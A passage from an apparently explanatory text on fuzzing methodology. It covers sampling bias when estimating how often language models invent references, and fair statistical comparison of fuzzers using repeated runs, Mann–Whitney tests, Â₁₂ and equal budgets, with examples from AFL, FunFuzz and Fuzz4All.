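A tester who knows what users ask for can sometimes calculate one figure from the other, but only if the rates for each type of topic come from prompts chosen at random within that type. If the fuzzer has also searched for the worst obscure topics, 60% is too high even for obscure topics in general. Testing a random sample of real requests is safer. Böhme notes that a fuzzer may draw its inputs from those a program receives in normal use, and that the statistical estimates then apply to that use.

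Selecting prompts that cause failures also distorts comparisons between models. Suppose two models each invent references on 10% of topics, but on different ones. If a fuzzer aimed at the first model collects 100 prompts on topics where that model invents references, the first model will fail on all 100 and the second on none, although the two are equally reliable. The tester could make the comparison fairer by fuzzing both models with the same effort and running both on the combined list of prompts.

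A fuzzer can establish that a failure is possible. One confirmed fabricated citation refutes the claim that a system never fabricates citations. Rerunning a prompt shows how often it fails, and changing it in controlled ways shows what makes it fail more often. Finding no failures is weaker evidence, because it covers only the kinds of input that the fuzzer can generate. For example, a clean result from English prompts doesn't show how the model answers in Portuguese.

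### Comparing fuzzers fairly

An evaluation of a new fuzzer should show that it beats an older one by more than luck or a larger testing budget would explain. Klees and colleagues examined 32 papers on software fuzzing and found a problem with every evaluation. Seventeen of the papers did not report the number of runs. *My Fuzzer Beats Them All!* (2021) summarises the recommendations of Klees and colleagues as 30 runs of 24 hours each, a statistical test and a measure of the size of the difference. It reports that none of the fuzzer proposals it examined strictly followed all the best practices.

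Klees and colleagues showed why these standards matter by comparing AFL with AFLFast, a modified version meant to find more crashes:

- **Repeated runs:** On nm, a program that lists the names in compiled files, one run of AFL found just over 1,200 crashing inputs and one run of AFLFast found about 800. Over 30 runs, the medians were about 400 for AFL and 1,250 for AFLFast.
- **Seeds:** Those runs on nm began with an empty file. When the fuzzers started from a small valid program, the medians were 23 and 24.
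- **Length:** With a third set of seeds, AFLFast led by four crashes to none after six hours, but AFL led by 14 to eight after 24 hours.
- **Counting:** On cxxfilt, AFLFast found significantly more "unique" crashes than AFL. When the researchers counted bugs by their fixes, the difference was no longer significant (p = 0.066).

They recommend the Mann–Whitney test, which ranks all the runs together to check whether one fuzzer's tend to rank higher. A related measure, Â₁₂, gives the size of the difference as the share of pairings in which the first fuzzer's run beats the second's, with ties counting half. If one fuzzer finds 12, 15 and 20 failures in three runs and another finds 9, 14 and 16, the first wins six of the nine pairings, so Â₁₂ is 0.67.

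Three runs of each fuzzer are too few for this test. Even if every run of one fuzzer beats every run of the other, the p-value is 0.10, because two of the 20 possible rankings are that one-sided. With four runs each, the lowest possible value is 0.03. A *t*-test can give a lower value with three runs, but it assumes the results are normally distributed, and three runs are too few to check that. *UNIFUZZ* (2020) notes that researchers disagree about statistical tests and advises reporting several measures, such as the mean, the median and the p-value.

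Over the three 24-hour runs in its evaluation, FunFuzz found 14 distinct failures in GCC's C compiler, compared with nine for Kitten. If the two fuzzers were equally good and their discoveries were independent, a gap at least that large would occur about 40% of the time. FunFuzz's lead over Fuzz4All, an earlier fuzzer that also uses a language model, is much more convincing on Clang's C++ compiler, where FunFuzz found 64 failures and Fuzz4All found 15.

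FunFuzz covered more of Clang's code than Kitten when both generated C programs, but it found fewer failures (24 versus 26). *SoK* (2024), a review of how researchers evaluate fuzzers, repeats the advice of Klees and colleagues that finding bugs should count for more than code coverage when judging a fuzzer.

The budgets must also be equal, and the result depends on whether they are measured in hours or in programs run. In 24 hours, FunFuzz covered 31.0% more of GCC's C++ compiler than Fuzz4All did, but it ran about 226,000 programs to Fuzz4All's 92,000. When both ran the same number of programs, the advantage was 14.1%. It was about 13% against five copies of Fuzz4All running in parallel for 24 hours.

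For language models, an equal number of prompts may not be an equal budget, because one fuzzer may use a tester model to write each prompt and another may not. Counting all tokens, including those for judging and reruns, gives a fairer comparison. The two fuzzers should also use the same version of the target model, the same verifier and the same rule for merging duplicates. Thirty runs of 1,000 prompts would take at least 30,000 replies for each fuzzer, so a tester with less money might have to use more runs of fewer prompts. Those shorter runs can't show which fuzzer does better in a long search.
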